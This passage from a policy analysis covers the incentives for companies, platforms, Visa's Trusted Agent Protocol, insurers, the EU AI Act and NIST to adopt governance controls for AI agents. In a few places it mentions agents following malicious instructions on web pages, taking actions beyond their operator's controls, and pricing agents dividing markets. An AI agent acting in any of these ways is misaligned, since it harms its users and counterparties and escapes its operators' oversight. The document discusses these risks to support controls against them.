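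|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | Sales to cautious customers, and access to shops that check agents | Engineering time, slower releases, more interrupted tasks | The default settings of their own product |
| Companies that deploy agents | Fewer costly mistakes, and records for disputes | The work of writing rules, and some blocked work | What their staff and suppliers do |
| Platforms | More business from customers who feel safe | The cost of building and running controls | Terms for everybody on the platform |
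| Payment networks | More purchases and less fraud | A directory of approved agents | Rules for banks and merchants, including who bears a loss |
| Insurers | Fewer claims and better information | The cost of assessing each customer | Conditions of cover |
| Governments | Less harm to the public | The cost of writing standards and supervising companies | Whatever the law requires |

### Companies in a hurry

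Companies that deploy agents would benefit from basic controls, but many skip them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that in early deployments, features and immediate value have come before security. Managers want to show a return on AI spending, and the quickest way to get an agent working is often unsafe.

An employee who wants an agent to book travel may give it their password. The booking site then records every booking as the employee's, so nobody can later tell which ones the agent made. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Developers also give agents permanent keys to other services, and anyone who obtains such a key can use it. Short-lived, narrowly limited credentials would reduce this danger, and the standards for issuing them already exist.

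Timing is therefore a bigger obstacle here than the lack of a standard. A team has to set up proper credentials before its agent does anything useful, while the benefit, a theft or dispute avoided, comes months later if at all. The post draws on public comments and discussions with companies in the field, some of which sell identity software, but its description of the shortcuts is plausible.

Asking a person to approve each risky action is easier to set up, but it works less well the more often an agent asks. An owner who gets 50 requests a day may start clicking "allow" without reading them. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login prompts until a tired user accepts one.

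Companies in regulated industries have a stronger reason to adopt a governance layer. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a lender whose agents extract data from loan applications, score the applicants and check for fraud. The software that coordinates the agents also applies lending regulations and the lender's own risk limits. The example is a design, and its authors work for a company in the business. But a lender must follow lending law whether or not it uses agents, so a rule that stops an unlawful loan protects the lender itself.

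Agent developers benefit less directly. A business customer may insist on logs and spending limits, but a consumer comparing two assistants may prefer the one that interrupts less. NIST concludes that the secure way for consumers to use an agent also has to be the easy way.

### Platforms that supply the controls

A platform vendor can make governance easier to adopt by building controls into products its customers already use. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. Nvidia sells the chips that many agents run on, so it gains if making agents safer leads hesitant customers to run more of them.

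Such controls need no industry-wide agreement, but they work only within the platform. Xiong and colleagues find that MCP servers still have inconsistent permission models, and that companies rely heavily on local agent isolation, audits and approvals. A platform's owner may not want to change this, because customers who have written their rules for one platform will find it harder to leave.

### How Visa recognises a shopper's agent

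Payment networks have a more immediate problem. According to Visa's *From bot to buyer*, purchases by agents often look like the behaviour that fraud systems are set to block. If a shop turns away a genuine customer's agent, the shop loses a sale and Visa loses a fee.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025 to help merchants tell AI agents that shop for users from malicious bots (Visa, 2025). According to the project's technical introduction, *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant must establish that the agent is legitimate, that it acts for a specific, authenticated user, and that it carries the user's valid instructions for the purchase.

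The agent proves its identity by signing each web request with a private key. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* says that merchants check the signature against a directory that Visa keeps. This invented example, in plain notation, shows the kind of information that a signature can cover:

```
request:      shoes.example/checkout
agent's key:  shopper-42
created:      14:02
expires:      14:07
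single use:   code 8f3a61
signature:    made with shopper-42's private key
```

The shop's software looks up *shopper-42* in the directory and uses the public key there to check the signature. A thief who copies the request can't use it at another shop, because the signature covers the web address. The thief can't reuse it at the same shop either, because the shop has already seen the code.

The agent's spending is limited by the user's instructions and by whoever approves the payment, not by a valid signature. If the user has authorised one pair of running shoes for up to $120, the shop can refuse an order for $150. The card's issuer also has to approve the payment, so it can decline anything above a limit set for that agent. Both checks are forms of regimentation, and they work even if the agent has misunderstood the user or followed a malicious instruction on a web page. But the agent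 could still buy the wrong shoes for $110, and the user, the shop and the agent's developer would have to settle who pays for the mistake.

### Why a card network can set the terms

Banks and merchants bear most of the losses from card fraud. The card network writes the rules that divide those losses between them, so it can compel adoption without a law. American card networks did this with chip cards. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader was generally liable for counterfeit-card fraud that a reader would have prevented. Visa could in the same way make merchants liable for fraud by agents whose signatures they had not checked. For now, it offers its Trusted Agent Protocol to merchants "who want to" recognise approved agents (*Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*).

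A merchant may have enough reason to check signatures anyway. For example, a shop might earn $20 on a genuine $100 order and lose $100 on a fraudulent one, including fees. It would then profit from accepting agents' orders only if fewer than one in six were fraudulent. If one in four orders from unidentified agents were fraudulent, the shop would lose an average of $10 per order and should block those agents. If signatures let it identify a group of agents with only one fraudulent order in 50, it would earn an average of $17.60 on each of their orders.

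However, a merchant gains nothing until agents sign their requests, and an agent's developer gains little from signing until merchants check the signatures. FIPA had the same problem, but Visa can work with both groups at once. It approves the agents, and it also wants to leave merchants with very little work. Visa's product chief said in Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* that the company was aiming for a set-up that didn't require merchants to write any code.

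Visa's protocol follows Web Bot Auth, a method of signing requests from bots and agents. Digital Transactions reports that Visa's rival Mastercard is building the same method into Mastercard Agent Pay, and that American Express will use it too, so a merchant shouldn't need a completely different identity check for each card. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises the checkout so that a shopper can complete a purchase through an assistant such as ChatGPT. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa is working to align its protocol with this one.

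The evidence that people use these schemes is weaker than the evidence that companies support them. Eco lists twelve launch partners for Visa's protocol, including Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft. Cloudflare says that agents built with its tools will be able to shop at millions of merchants, but this describes only potential use. Visa's announcement mentioned a 4,700% surge in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites, but traffic includes visits that don't lead to a purchase. The number of completed purchases with a verified signature would be a much better measure of use.

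### What an insurer could require

An insurer that covers damage caused by agents has a financial interest in preventing it. If a company has a 1% chance each year of a €2 million loss, the expected loss is €20,000 a year. A policy engine that halved the risk would save the insurer €10,000 a year on average, some of which it could pass on as a lower premium. The insurer could also refuse to cover companies without such controls, as cyber insurers often do with companies that lack two-step login.

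Insurers can also check whether a company does what it says, which browsers reading P3P policies could not. If a company says it runs a policy engine but leaves it switched off, the insurer can ask for the logs after a loss and refuse to pay. The company therefore has a reason to keep the engine running as well as to buy it.

Losses that involve several companies are harder to insure. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts to each other, which protects trade secrets but makes liability harder to assign. Insurers also need a history of incidents to set a price. If they can't tell how much a control reduces losses, they may exclude agents from cover, and then their customers get no discount for installing the control.

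### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models apply to agents too, and calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary". European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, postponed some of the most demanding duties. The main dates are now:

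| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2026 | A duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI; formal powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on output from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
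| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI has little effect on dealings between agents. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, published by AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, notes that the duty doesn't cover an agent that talks only to other machines. A restaurant's agent that bids for fish against other agents would not have to identify itself under this rule.

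The high-risk duties come closer to requiring a governance layer, because they include automatic record-keeping and human oversight. A company could meet them partly with a policy engine and a log, but the Act does not require that design or a shared identity system. The duties also depend on what an agent is used for rather than how much freedom it has, so they apply to a hiring agent but usually not to one that orders office supplies.

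The rules for general-purpose models put more of the burden on the companies that train them. Whether a model counts as posing "systemic risk" can depend partly on its autonomy and use of tools. If it does, its developer must manage the risks of using it in agents. This encourages developers to build rules into the model and test it before release, rather than create institutions to govern how agents interact.

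The postponement was partly due to late technical standards. According to the new regulation, delays in preparing them and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even with the law in place, somebody still had to specify what a company must do to comply. Companies also have a reason to release high-risk systems before the duties begin, because systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents that change often may lose this exemption quickly.

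The EU's AI Office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies under its supervision to make them cooperate with an investigation. For a company with an annual turnover of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day. It is less clear how often the office will use its powers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office spent the previous year supporting companies and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. As with Global Privacy Control, a large penalty will deter few companies if they don't expect to incur it.

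### What NIST has published

American standards work on agents is voluntary. NIST (2026) published a request for information about agent security on 8 January. In February, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), to ask companies how they identify agents and which standards they use. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), also from February, NIST promises voluntary guidelines and support for industry-led standards.

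More specific guidance came in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting the agent down and notifying the government. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". Its main audience is organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. If companies followed its advice to share information about incidents, insurers could set prices more easily.

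*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, is the second post in NIST's series on agent identity. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, open for comment until 18 December. Detailed security controls are taking longer. NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October, lists sets of controls for single agents and for multi-agent systems as proposals. The only downloadable outline on the page covers predictive AI.

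Voluntary guidance can still create pressure. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers put in their contracts. The US government, a very large buyer, could require agents to carry a verifiable identity before it used them. But it would first have to agree on a single system for establishing those identities. US official Doug Cossa said the government had no such system across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026).

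Neither the AI Act nor NIST's guidance requires companies to install a governance layer made specifically for agents. The Act regulates certain uses and certain models, and lets companies choose their controls.

### How common are safeguards?

The best measurement of a safeguard in use comes from Wang and colleagues' random sample of 1,000 public MCP servers. Among the servers that either responded or requested credentials, about 32% required a login in October 2026 and 33% in November.

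Some of these two thirds may still be safe, because a server that offers public documentation may not need a login, and others may ask for one only when an agent calls a particular tool. The sample also leaves out servers inside companies, where the most sensitive data are.

The Stacklok survey described earlier suggests that many companies have connected agents to real systems, but it doesn't show how many of them check each action against a policy. Private policy engines could be much more common than the public evidence suggests.

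### When the benefit goes to somebody else

The adoption model can show why an internal policy engine and a shared institution may fare differently, but it needs two additions. Let *A* be the value of access that only members get, such as entry to a marketplace. Let *g* be what a company would earn from conduct that the rules forbid. If the rules are reliably applied, a company should adopt them when:

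```
u + b × n + A > c + g
```

As before, *u* is the unilateral benefit, *b* the benefit from each other adopter, *n* the number of other adopters and *c* the cost.

Suppose a retailer loses €150,000 a year to mistaken or fraudulent refunds issued by its agent. A policy engine would prevent 60% of these losses, so *u* is €90,000. The engine costs €40,000 a year to run and maintain, and wrongly blocked refunds cost another €10,000. The retailer therefore gains €40,000 a year even if no other company installs an engine, and it would break even if the engine prevented only a third of the losses. It forgoes no profit by obeying the rule, because bad refunds never made it money.

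Now suppose 20 fish traders could join a shared institution with a public rulebook and penalties for collusion. Each member would pay €50,000 a year and gain €5,000 from better records, plus €4,000 for every other member. Joining would benefit a trader only if at least 12 others joined. If all 20 did, each would have a net gain of €31,000 a year.

But suppose eight of the traders earn €40,000 a year each by dividing the market between them. Joining would cost each of them €90,000, including the lost profit, and bring in at most €81,000, so they stay out even if everybody else joins. The 12 honest traders then have only 11 partners each. Their benefit falls to €49,000, which is less than their cost of joining, and the institution fails although most of the traders wanted it.

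A gatekeeper could make adoption worthwhile. If the auction house admitted only members, and access to its fish was worth €100,000 a year to each trader, even a colluding trader would gain by being the first and only one to join, with €105,000 in benefits against €90,000 in costs. The auction house would have a good reason to require membership, because collusion among buyers lowers the price of fish and therefore the house's commission.

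Other gatekeepers will not always lose money from the harm a rule is meant to prevent. Visa has a reason to care whether a shopper authorised a purchase, but much less reason to care whether two sellers' agents have divided a market. An agent platform can write terms that protect its own business but not the people its customers' agents deal with. A platform with stricter terms than its rivals may also lose developers to them.

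The incentive also depends on the rule, even within one company. The retailer could add a second rule to its engine to stop its pricing agent from dividing a market with a competitor, which would take a few lines of code and perhaps an hour's work. But if dividing the market earned €40,000 a year, the retailer would have no financial reason to add the rule unless a regulator was likely to catch it colluding.
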